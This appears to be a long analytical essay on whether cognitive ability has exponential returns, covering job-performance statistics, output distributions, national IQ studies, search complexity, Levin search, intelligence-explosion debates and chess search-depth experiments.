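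*Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that intelligence has little to do with any particular everyday decision, but that its small benefits accumulate over a lifetime as the random noise cancels out. The benefits do accumulate, but only by addition. If the quality of one decision correlates at 0.1 with ability, the total quality of a hundred such decisions correlates at about 0.7 with it. The relation between ability and the total is still a straight line, with less scatter around it.

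Ability can, however, have nearly exponential effects when people reinvest their gains. Suppose each SD of ability adds one percentage point to the annual return on a person's savings. After 40 years, savings are 1.46 times as large at 7 percent as at 6 percent, and 1.45 times as large at 8 percent as at 7 percent. Each SD therefore multiplies savings by a nearly constant factor. The Swedish finding that one SD of ability goes with about 60 percent more capital income is consistent with this, but inheritance or shifting income to reduce taxes could also explain it. It is harder to establish whether knowledge compounds in the same way, so that people who learn faster early on learn even faster later.

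### Competition

*Complexity no Bar to AI* also gives a chess example. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the best chess program in 2016, Komodo, was rated about 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game against Carlsen. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time, so its odds of winning would rise from about 16 to 1 in a single game to about 500 to 1 in the match.

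An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it differs from the chance of winning. A score of 0.94 could mean that Komodo wins 88 percent of games and draws the rest, in which case it would never lose a match. Still, a small advantage in each game becomes a larger one over a long match. A player with a 55 percent chance of winning each game wins a five-game match 59 percent of the time and a 101-game match about 84 percent of the time.

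A longer match makes the better player more likely to win without improving that player's moves. Once a player wins 99.8 percent of matches, more skill barely raises the win rate, just as more ability barely raises the success rate on easy items in the Rasch model.

Competition has larger effects on rewards. The essay's examples include a horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second and a shipping company that removes the last one or two percent of inefficiency from its routes. Suppose the company earns 100 million dollars and spends 97 million. If it delivers the same parcels for 1.5 percent less, its profit rises by nearly half, from 3 million to about 4.5 million.

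The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the standard account of such markets in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). His model has two conditions. The first is that quantity is a poor substitute for quality, so hearing several mediocre singers doesn't add up to hearing one outstanding singer. The second is that one person can serve a large market at little extra cost, as a singer can through recordings. Buyers then concentrate on the best performers, and small differences in talent bring large differences in income. The effect depends on how many customers one person can reach, so the same singer would have out-earned her rivals by much less before recorded music. The model explains why earnings can be convex in talent even if listeners consider the star only slightly better.

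Shockley observed that the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100 percent more than the average one while producing ten times as much. He concluded that managers should hire the very best researchers, even at higher salaries.

### Teams

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of teamwork named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each member of a team does one task, and the value of the team's output is proportional to all the members' quality scores multiplied together, where a score of 1 means that the worker never makes a mistake. Ten workers who each score 0.95 produce 60 percent of what a perfect team would, and ten who each score 0.90 produce 35 percent. The better team produces 72 percent more, although each member is less than 6 percent better.

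No single member causes that gap. If one person improves from 0.90 to 0.95 while the others stay the same, the team's output rises by less than 6 percent. The team's output is linear in each member's quality, with a slope that depends on the quality of their colleagues.

Kremer's model also predicts that good workers will end up together. If two workers have skill 0.9 and two have skill 0.6, pairing like with like gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17, while mixed pairs give 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. A firm that already has good staff gains most from another good worker, so it can outbid its rivals. Pay would then rise more and more steeply with skill across the economy, because skilled workers also have skilled colleagues. In a study that tracked individuals but not their colleagues, this could look like an exponential effect of individual ability.

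### How skewed output is

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, assembled the largest body of data on individual output, 198 samples with 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A Pareto curve, also called a power law, fitted better than a normal curve in 186 of the samples. On a Pareto curve, the number of people who reach a given output falls by the same factor each time that output doubles, so extreme performers are much more common than on a normal curve.

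Most of the people studied were researchers, 490,185 in all, who published 943,224 articles in the top five journals of each of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. A Pareto curve fit the data better than a bell curve in all 54 fields. About 66 percent of the researchers published fewer papers than average. Similarly, 71 percent of professional basketball players scored fewer points than average, and 83 percent of Emmy nominees had fewer nominations than average. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out supervisors' ratings because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve.

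They compared only two curves, and a Pareto curve can fit the data better than a normal one without fitting well. A lognormal curve, which Shockley's model predicts, might have fitted better still. *Leaky Pipelines* makes this criticism of power-law claims in general.

The way people were selected matters too. Researchers had to publish at least once in a leading journal to enter the sample, and many of the sports samples included only medallists or the top few hundred players of all time. Marritt explains in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* that sampling only the upper tail of a normal curve produces skewed data. Among people more than two standard deviations above average on a normal trait, 61 percent fall below the group's own average, close to the 66 percent of researchers who fell below theirs.

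O'Boyle and Aguinis also found that mistakes are skewed. In all 17 of their samples of negative performance, including fielding errors in baseball and yellow cards in football, the Pareto curve fitted better than the normal one. They see this as further support, but it also suggests that much of the skew comes from opportunity, since a fielder who plays more games makes more errors as well as more catches. To reduce the effect of career length, they looked at single teams in a single season. The Pareto curve fitted better in 84 of 94 such samples of positive performance and 52 of 67 of negative performance. These samples are small, though, and teammates can still differ widely in playing time.

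Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme skew came from the measures used. Their abstract lists seven conditions for a fair test. A measure must reflect behaviour, combine several behaviours, cover the full range of performers and of performance, apply to a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and be free of distorting incentives. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, they showed that measures that broke one or more conditions could produce heavy skew, while results from measures closer to the conditions fitted a normal curve better.

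Their conditions on the range of performers and the time period are hard to dispute. The requirement to combine several behaviours is less neutral, because adding up many separate amounts pushes any total towards a bell curve. The requirement to measure behaviour instead of results suits an employer who wants to judge staff fairly, but a scientist who makes one great discovery may behave much like colleagues who make none. The reply shows that people's behaviour at work is much less skewed than the counts suggest, but it doesn't show the same for their results.

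Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, expanded the dispute from two curves to four families of output distribution and linked each family to a different cause. A lognormal curve suggests that people's output grows in proportion to what they have already produced. A curve with an exponential tail suggests that people add to their output at steady rates that differ from person to person. The exponential tail was the most likely shape in about three-quarters of the 229 samples. It is thinner than a Pareto tail. "Exponential" here describes how quickly high performers become rare, so the finding is not evidence that ability has an exponential effect.

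Aguinis and O'Boyle (2014), in *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, attribute the rise of star performers to changes in the nature of work. If they are right, stars emerged without a matching change in the distribution of ability, and the same workforce's performance could follow a bell curve in one economy and a skewed distribution in another.

### How much of the skew ability explains

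O'Boyle and Aguinis had no ability scores for their 633,263 people, so their data can show only that output is unequal. Luck, opportunity and earlier success could produce the same curves. Commenters on the post about Shockley's paper raise the Matthew effect, in which early success brings money, students and attention that make later success easier. Zener (1970) included environmental factors in his theory of skewed success. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review, examines how much people *predictably* differ and concludes that large differences in performance are important but often oversold.

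Correlations between ability and output put a rough limit on ability's share. Suppose output is lognormal, its logarithm has a standard deviation of σ, and ability correlates at r with that logarithm along a straight line. Each SD of ability then multiplies expected output by

exp(r × σ).

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) estimated how widely output varies among workers in the same job. Excluding sales jobs, the standard deviation of output was about 19 percent of the average in simple jobs, 32 percent in moderately complex ones and 48 percent in the most complex. The table combines these figures with the three estimates of validity from the job-performance literature. Its last row is for laboratories where the researcher at the 95th percentile is assumed to publish fifty times as much as the one at the 5th.

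| Kind of work | r = 0.22 | r = 0.31 | r = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Moderately complex jobs | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Most complex jobs | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| Research (assumed) | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.83 |

If r is 0.31, a researcher three SDs above average in ability would publish only about three times as much as one of average ability, even in the assumed laboratories. Ability would account for about a tenth of the variance in log output, and most of the fifty-fold gap would have other causes.

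The table assumes that the effect is exponential to estimate its size, so it cannot be used to test whether the effect is exponential. In most jobs, the difference between an exponential and a linear effect would be too small to notice. In the most complex jobs, where r is 0.31, the exponential rule predicts that a worker at +3 SD produces 1.53 times as much as a worker of average ability, while a linear rule predicts 1.45 times as much. The two rules would make clearly different predictions about people who could be found and measured only in fields such as research, where output varies enormously.

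The wider spread of output in complex jobs fits the idea that ability matters more when work has more steps. But Hunter and colleagues measured the spread, and a steeper linear relationship between ability and output could widen it just as a curved one could.

To show that ability itself has an exponential effect, researchers need ability scores and output data for the same people, over a wide range of both. Studies of mathematical olympiad contestants come closest, but the exponential slope they find reflects both the contestants' choice of career and their productivity.

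### Countries

Some researchers have looked for the exponential effect in national averages. Dickerson (2006), in *Exponential Correlation of IQ and the Wealth of Nations*, fitted curves relating income per head to average IQ in groups of 81 and 185 countries, using IQ estimates compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a quadratic. Each ten-point increase in average IQ was associated with roughly twice the income per head.

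Coyle, Rindermann and colleagues (2017), in *Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity*, used international school assessments to measure ability. They compared countries on six measures: innovation, competitiveness, economic freedom, income, wealth, and achievement in science and technology. The relation between ability and each measure steepened at higher levels of ability, both for average students and for the most able. In the 2018 journal version, they interpret the result as support for "cognitive capitalism", the theory that increases in ability amplify increases in productivity.

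The national IQ figures are weak evidence. Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 countries and estimated the other 104 by averaging the scores of neighbouring or similar countries. Many of the measured averages came from small or unrepresentative samples. Tests written in rich countries may also measure familiarity with schooling as much as ability. School assessments such as PISA use better samples, but they test 15-year-olds who are still in school and leave out many of the poorest countries.

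Wealth also raises test scores, which explains some of the correlation. Richer countries have better nutrition, less childhood disease and longer schooling, and average IQ rose substantially in many countries as they grew richer during the twentieth century. Income can also differ for reasons other than ability. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and income per head in the South is now well over ten times that in the North.

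There are at most a couple of hundred countries to compare, and many share a history, a region or an economic system, so a few clusters can determine the shape of a fitted curve. An exponential fit also isn't specific to ability. National incomes differ by large factors because growth compounds, so almost anything that correlates with prosperity will fit the logarithm of income better than income itself. The indices of competitiveness, innovation and economic freedom have no natural unit, so a curved relationship between ability and one of these indices may only reflect how the index's makers awarded points.

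The size of the effect also needs explaining. If a country's income doubles with every ten points of average IQ, it rises 2.8 times with every 15 points, whereas a Swedish man who scores 15 points above another earns about 20 percent more from work. Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that a nation's average IQ matters much more to its citizens than their own scores do, which could be true if skilled people make each other more productive, as in Kremer's teams. Poor measurement, reverse causation and differences in institutions could also produce the gap. For individuals, Coyle had himself reported in 2015 that the relations among g, aptitude tests and college grades are mostly linear. If the national curve is real, it may come from how people's work combines rather than from a steeper effect on each person's output.

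## What the theory of computation says about brute-force search

A problem with b options at each of d steps has b^d candidate solutions, so ten options at each of twenty steps give 10^20. If a solver knows enough to discard half the options at every step without ever discarding the right one, only 5^20, or about 10^14, candidates remain. This knowledge divides the work by 2^20, or about a million.

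Extra computing helps far less, because a computer ten times as fast can search problems only one step longer in the same time. The table shows the longest problem a solver can search completely with a given number of trials.

| Trials available | Ten options per step | Five options per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 14 steps | 20 steps |
| 10^15 | 15 steps | 21 steps |
| 10^20 | 20 steps | 28 steps |

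More computing adds steps to the longest problem a solver can search, while knowing which half of the options to discard at each step makes that problem about 1.4 times as long, whatever the computing budget. Brute force can still make up for lacking that knowledge on a particular problem. With a million times the computing, the less informed solver can search 20 steps instead of 14. But on a forty-step problem, it would need a trillion times the computing to match the better informed solver.

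### Knowledge measured in bits

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates in half. If a solver has k bits of reliable knowledge about where the solution is, the number of trials falls by a factor of 2^k. Discarding half the options at each of twenty steps takes 20 bits. Knowing one number in the combination of a lock with forty numbers on its dial provides 5.3 bits, and a tenfold increase in computing power is equivalent to 3.3 bits. If computing power doubled every two years, a brute-force searcher would wait forty years for the equivalent of 20 bits.

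Small errors in the knowledge greatly reduce the saving. Suppose the rule for discarding options keeps the right one 95 percent of the time. Over twenty steps, it keeps the whole solution 36 percent of the time. A solver would first search the candidates that follow the rule at every step, then those that break it once, then twice, and so on. The average saving over blind search would be about 3,000-fold instead of a million-fold. With a rule that is right 90 percent of the time, it would be about 300-fold.

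Brute force also does better when many answers are acceptable. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of trials for a blind search that never repeats itself. If n of N candidates are solutions, it is

(N + 1)/(n + 1).

Searching 10^20 candidates without repeats takes an average of about 5 × 10^19 tries if there is one solution and about 10^14 if there are a million. Having many solutions can therefore save as much work as 19 bits of knowledge.

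Bits can also measure intelligence in Newell and Simon's sense, as whatever keeps a search short. A solver who succeeds after 1,000 trials where blind search would need 5 × 10^19 has shortened the search by a factor of 5 × 10^16, or about 55 bits. This measure does not distinguish reasoning from remembering the answer, so it does not isolate general intelligence. It is also logarithmic by definition, like the Elo scale. Experiments would have to determine whether each SD of g adds a fixed number of bits.

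### Alpha-beta pruning

Chess programs show exactly how much work a piece of reasoning can save. A simple program looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies, scoring the final positions, and assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking eight moves ahead, four by each player, leads to about 35^8, or 2.25 trillion, final positions.

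Alpha-beta pruning skips most of the positions in the game tree. Suppose White has found a chess move that leads to an even game and is now considering another. If Black's first reply to the new move wins White's queen for nothing, White can reject the move without examining the other 34 replies, because Black already has one that leaves White worse off than the even game. A program that prunes this way reaches the same result as one that examines the whole tree.

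At best, the number of final positions for an even number of moves d falls from b^d to

2 × b^(d/2) − 1.

To show that White can get at least an even game, the program needs only one good move for White in each position, but it must examine every reply by Black. Half the moves in each line then have one option instead of 35, which leaves 35^4 lines of play. To show that White can get no more than an even game, the program must examine another 35^4 lines, with the roles reversed. The two sets share one line, in which both sides play their best moves. In total, the program examines about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion.

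The program achieves this saving only if it tries the best moves first, and it prunes nothing if it always tries them last. Pearl showed in *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm* that when the final scores are random, the number of options per move effectively falls, on average, from b to x/(1 − x), where x is the positive solution of x^b + x = 1.

| Order of moves | Effective options per move | Final positions, eight moves ahead |
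|---|---|---|
| Best last | 35 | 2.25 trillion |
| Random | about 13 | roughly a billion |
| Best first | about 6 | 3 million |

Logic alone therefore accounts for most of the saving, and knowledge of which moves are promising accounts for the rest. Programs can get much of this knowledge from the search itself, by searching one move deep, then two, then three, and each time starting with the moves that looked best in the previous round. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) measured how well this worked in strong programs for chess, draughts and Othello. In positions the programs had searched deeply, the first move they tried was enough to prune the rest over 90 percent of the time. Near the ends of the tree, where the programs had no earlier search to draw on, the figure fell to about 75 percent for Othello.

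Plaat and colleagues also report that four chess programs examined only 1.2 to 2.2 times as many positions as the usual theoretical minimum, but they argue that the true minimum is lower. Two moves may both refute an opponent's plan, but one may leave far fewer replies to examine, for example because it starts a series of checks. A search can also save work by recognizing when different orders of moves lead to the same position. In chess, this cut the minimal tree for a nine-move search by a factor of four.

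Alpha-beta pruning seems obvious once explained. The chess-programming page *Alpha Beta* quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who observed that people play this way but the first chess programmers, including Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, failed to notice it. With perfect move ordering, this insight lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same work, but each further move still multiplies the number of positions.

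### No free lunch

Alpha-beta pruning depends on the structure of two-player games, in which one good reply is enough to refute a move. A combination lock has no such structure, since a failed combination gives no information about the others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) discusses a theorem about such problems that Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that if every possible problem is equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average, not counting repeated trials.

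Suppose four closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and all 16 ways of filling them are equally likely. If we open one box, eight ways remain, and any other box contains a 1 in exactly four of them, so what we have seen doesn't help us choose the next box. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that if n boxes can each hold k values and we have opened m of them, k^(n−m) ways of filling the rest remain. With twenty boxes that each hold a 0 or a 1, opening ten leaves 1,024 possibilities, and any closed box contains a 1 in half of them.

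The theorem implies that a walker looking for the lowest point of a landscape would do as well going uphill as downhill, averaged over all possible landscapes. This is because in almost all of those landscapes, the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next.

Igel and Toussaint show exactly when the theorem holds, and real landscapes don't meet the condition. All search methods perform equally only if shuffling the heights on a map among its grid squares always produces a map as likely as the original. Any limit on how steep the ground can be breaks this condition, because some shuffles would put a summit next to a valley floor. Igel and Toussaint also show that few collections of equally likely problems meet the condition. For the four boxes, only 31 of the 65,535 possible collections do. This count matters less than the argument about steepness, since nobody draws real problems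 from a list of all possible collections.

Data compression provides further evidence that real data has structure. A computer can hardly ever shorten a file of random digits, but *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that real datasets are highly compressible. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proposes treating problems as the output of unknown computer programs, all weighted equally, which makes problems with simple patterns more likely than random ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind no free lunch absurd for any real situation.

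Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool, not as a claim about the world, to show that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems it is applied to. He also correctly points out that knowing the world is not random doesn't tell us which method suits it. But this is compatible with general intelligence. If real problems share some structure, such as nearby candidates having similar quality or simple patterns continuing, a solver who exploits that structure will beat blind search in many fields.

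### Easy to check, hard to find

A problem can have a lot of structure that nobody knows how to exploit. One example is the problem of setting 100 switches to obey every rule in a long list, where each rule mentions three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 62 is on". A computer can check any one setting almost instantly, but trying all 2^100 settings at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

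Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve that fast. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

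If P ≠ NP, a perfect verifier does not make a solution easy to find. Insight would be limited as well as brute force, because no single clever method could solve all the hard cases quickly. But a clever method could still greatly reduce the work. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from. In 1962, Richard Bellman published a faster method, as did Michael Held and Richard Karp independently. It uses the fact that the best way to finish a trip depends on which cities remain and where the salesman is now, but not on the order of earlier visits. It takes roughly 400 million steps for 20 cities. Each extra city still slightly more than doubles the work, so the method is impractical for a few hundred cities.

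A proof that P = NP would not necessarily make searching easy, because a method whose running time grows with the hundredth power of the problem's size would count as fast in theory but be useless in practice.

### Searching for the insight itself

Since an insight can be written as a short program, a computer could search for the insight instead of the solution. Leonid Levin described a way to do this in 1973. His method runs all possible programs in turns, with half as much time for a program each time its length grows by one bit, and checks whatever they produce. If some program ℓ bits long can solve the problem in time t, Levin's search solves it in about

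2^ℓ × t,

plus the time for checking. The factor 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem becomes. As problems grow, the time Levin's search takes therefore grows no faster than the time the best program takes. If P = NP, we already have a method that finds solutions to 3-SAT problems in polynomial time, where solutions exist, even though nobody knows which of its programs would do the work.

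The constant makes Levin's search useless for most purposes. A program of only 125 characters contains 1,000 bits, and no computer could run all 2^1000 (about 10^301) possible programs of that length.

Levin's formula nevertheless shows when brute force can replace insight. Finding an idea that can be expressed in ℓ bits takes about 2^ℓ attempts. A search space of 10^20 candidates corresponds to about 66 bits, so if a 30-bit program could solve the problem quickly, searching for the program would take much less computation than testing the candidates. If the shortest useful program had 1,000 bits, testing the candidates would take less. A long program can still be worth finding if people will use it on many problems.

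The length of an idea depends on what the searcher already knows. Bowen's shortcut for opening the lock is a short idea for someone who knows modular arithmetic, but anyone else would have to discover the arithmetic too. Accumulated knowledge, like the Logic Theorist's stored theorems, therefore reduces the search needed to find further insights.

### Whether hard problems limit the returns to intelligence

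In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses the difficulty of such problems to argue that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns. He is replying to the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a smarter one until machines far surpass people, all within a very short time. Most interesting problems, he says, become much harder as they grow. Computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot solve the exact equations for molecules with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the system doubles in size.

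If designing a mind is similar, and the work grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, Naam calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 percent. The gains would keep shrinking, and their total would approach one further doubling.

These figures depend on the square, but they also assume that every AI starts its design from nothing and has the same amount of time. If each AI could build on the work of its predecessors, the successive levels would be about 2, 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8 times the team's intelligence, rising by nearly two units per generation with no ceiling. Neither version produces a sudden takeoff, so his main conclusion holds, but intelligence is not limited to one doubling if the AIs can build on earlier work.

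He also gives the example of Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and many computers to design better chips that then help it design the next ones. The time its chips took to double in power stayed roughly constant. This is evidence against a runaway process, but it is also much faster growth than his own model predicts. Intel was also spending more on research over the same years, so we can't tell from this example how much growth feedback alone would produce.

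*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, expands this kind of argument into a chain of premises and attacks nearly all of them. The first is that most tasks requiring intelligence belong to hard classes such as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. Gwern replies that such classifications concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which people rarely need. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1.9 million places worldwide that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

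Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, supports this reply. AlphaFold 2, a program that learned from known protein structures, predicts many folded shapes accurately without simulating the physics. But the reply doesn't cover every problem. Cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, and for some NP-hard problems, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard. The opening premise is false as a general rule, though some important tasks fit it.

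According to the next premises, agents can solve only small instances of hard problems, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Gwern objects that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as the speedups from faster chips and better code, and that a powerful agent can acquire more computers. How much these advantages help depends on how the work grows with the problem's size N.

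| Work grows as | With 1,000 times the computing | With a million times |
|---|---|---|
| N² | 32 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
| N³ | 10 times as large | 100 times as large |
| 2^N | 10 units larger | 20 units larger |

The objection succeeds for the first two rows, but Naam's side is right about the last, where an agent that can handle 100 units would need a million times the computing to handle 120. On such problems, an agent can get far ahead only by approximating, exploiting the structure of typical cases or changing the problem, all of which require knowledge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly argues that P ≠ NP would presumably limit brains as well as computers, and that machines could surpass people without solving every NP problem quickly if their heuristics, though imperfect, were better than ours.

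The argument then assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, and that these have small consequences in the long run. Neither assumption holds in general, because competition can magnify small advantages, and some advantages compound. Gwern notes that a cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Intelligence does not seem to rise in proportion, yet people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. This shows that intelligence can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns. Animal intelligence has no agreed unit, so we cannot tell from these numbers how fast the returns diminish.

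The last step in the argument is that if each AI has only small effects, all of them together will too. Gwern answers that software is easy to copy, so millions of machines no cleverer than people could still change society. This is convincing for work that many agents can divide. But if a search doubles in size with each unit added to the problem, a million copies could only handle a problem about 20 units larger in the same time.

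Gwern therefore refutes the general argument that hard problems must keep the effects of AI small. Naam's narrower claim, that self-improvement will bring diminishing returns, could still be true. Complexity theory cannot settle it, because nobody knows how the work of designing a mind grows with the mind's intelligence.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September 2026, Naam relies more on data from AI companies than before. He estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He reports that OpenAI's models completed, without help, 86 percent of the company's internal research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. He also expects machines to far surpass people in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. On the other side, Noahpinion's *Does it really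 matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration in progress at the AI company Anthropic. The report uses unpublished data, so outsiders cannot easily check that guess.

### Problems without a given search space

All these results assume that someone has already defined the candidates and the test for a solution. A town council that wants to revive its main street has no list of possible plans, and its members may disagree about whether success means more shops, more visitors or happier residents. For such problems, deciding what to look for can be the main insight.

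*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that no procedure can take over this decision completely. A frame is a choice of what to consider and what counts as success. A procedure for judging frames must also specify what to check and what counts as adequate, so writing one means choosing another frame. The paper still holds that some frames clearly work better than others for a given problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* finds a similar gap in learning theory, which requires a preference for some hypotheses over others but leaves people to choose that preference.

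Warehouse robots, an example in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, show how reframing a problem can help. Engineers could search for years for software that lets a robot find its way by sight, or they could put barcodes on the floor. Even a complete search of the possible vision programs would miss the barcodes, because they are not a vision program.

However, finding a new description may itself be a search, as Newell and Simon suggested about the chessboard puzzle. Someone could widen the warehouse search to include changes to the building, and Levin's search already includes every method that a program can express. Widening the search works in principle for the warehouse, because it is easy to check whether robots arrive at the right shelf. But it adds many more possibilities, so knowing where to look matters even more.

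The reply fails without a good test. Suppose one plan in a million is good, and a test passes every good plan but also one bad plan in 10,000. About 100 bad plans will pass for each good one, and a longer search will produce more of both in the same proportion. For the test to be useful on its own, false passes would have to be rarer than good plans.

A reliable test may also be slow. If the council needs a year to find out whether a plan works, it can test forty plans in forty years, which is worth a little over five bits. The remaining bits would have to come from what its members know about towns.

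## Experiments that trade search against knowledge in games

A chess program scores the positions at the end of its look-ahead with a formula called its evaluation function. A simple one counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's total. One that encodes more chess knowledge also includes factors such as how exposed each king is.

Suppose a chess program could take a pawn with its queen, but a second pawn defends the first. If the program searches only one move ahead and counts pieces, it will take the pawn and then lose its queen. It would avoid this mistake if it searched one move further, which would include the recapture, or if its evaluation function had a rule against leaving a queen where a pawn can take it. The deeper search requires more computing time on every move, while the rule requires some thought from a programmer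 and a little extra computation in each position.

*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) starts from two extremes. A program with perfect knowledge would need no search, and one that could search every line of play to the end of the game would need no knowledge beyond the rules. Neither is possible in an interesting game, so real programs combine search and knowledge. Researchers can vary each separately and count the games won, which makes games the best place to measure how much of one replaces a given amount of the other.

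### What an extra level of search is worth

Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, each a single player's turn. Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, looked eight plies ahead when it won its first championship in 1978. In 1983 it became the first computer to earn the title of master, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*.

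Ken Thompson played Belle against otherwise identical copies of itself that searched one ply less deeply. In his 1982 experiment, which covered depths from three to eight plies, each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, equivalent to a score of about 80 percent, and the gain did not shrink with depth. In a second experiment a year later, each extra ply added 217 points on average, with a slight hint that the gains shrank from six plies onwards.

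Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed these and similar experiments and concluded that none included enough games to show whether the gains were constant. Belle played only 20 games in each match. By Heinz's formula, a program that scores 80 percent over 20 games could have a true expected score from about 62 to 97 percent, or a lead of 90 to 600 Elo points.

Heinz then ran 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program.

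| Depths compared, in plies | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 and 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell by half between the second row and the last. Much of the fall comes from draws, which became more common as both sides played better. But the deeper version also won a smaller share of the games that had a winner, down from 85 to 75 percent.

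If each extra ply added the same number of rating points, returns to computing would still diminish, because each ply would need about six times as much computing as the one before, even with the best possible alpha-beta pruning.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that deeper search brings diminishing returns in chess, as it does in Othello and draughts. In their view, chess had looked like an exception because two features of the experiments hid the effect. Chess programs made many mistakes for a deeper search to exploit, and games between copies of the same program lasted unusually long, which gave the deeper version more chances to exploit them. Heinz thought their statistics too weak to prove this, though his own results support their conclusion.

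If search and knowledge can replace each other, extra search should help a program more when the program has less knowledge. In 1990 the team behind the chess machine Hitech compared it with Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. An extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. The difference is in the expected direction, but each match had only 16 games, so it could easily be chance. Guid and Bratko (2007) used three programs to analyse over 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns depends partly on the quality of a program's evaluation function, so an extra ply has no single value, even within chess.

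### What was brute force in Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that narrowly beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, began partly as a test of brute force. Hsu, who designed its chips, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. The Deep Blue team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add 600 points, enough to raise a master-level machine from 2200 to 2800, around the level of a world champion.

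The finished Deep Blue had 480 custom chips and examined 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's rate at two a second. His knowledge of where to look made up for a hundred-million-fold disadvantage in search, or about 27 bits in the sense of the previous section. This figure probably understates his knowledge, because Deep Blue also had a great deal of chess knowledge.

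By the 1997 match, speed was no longer the main concern of Deep Blue's designers. They tried to build into each chip every evaluation rule they could find in chess books, and rules to correct the known weaknesses of computer players. Deep Blue therefore relied on both search and human knowledge, and the match result doesn't show how much each contributed. The AI researcher Richard Sutton nevertheless reads its victory as a triumph of massive search over human knowledge.

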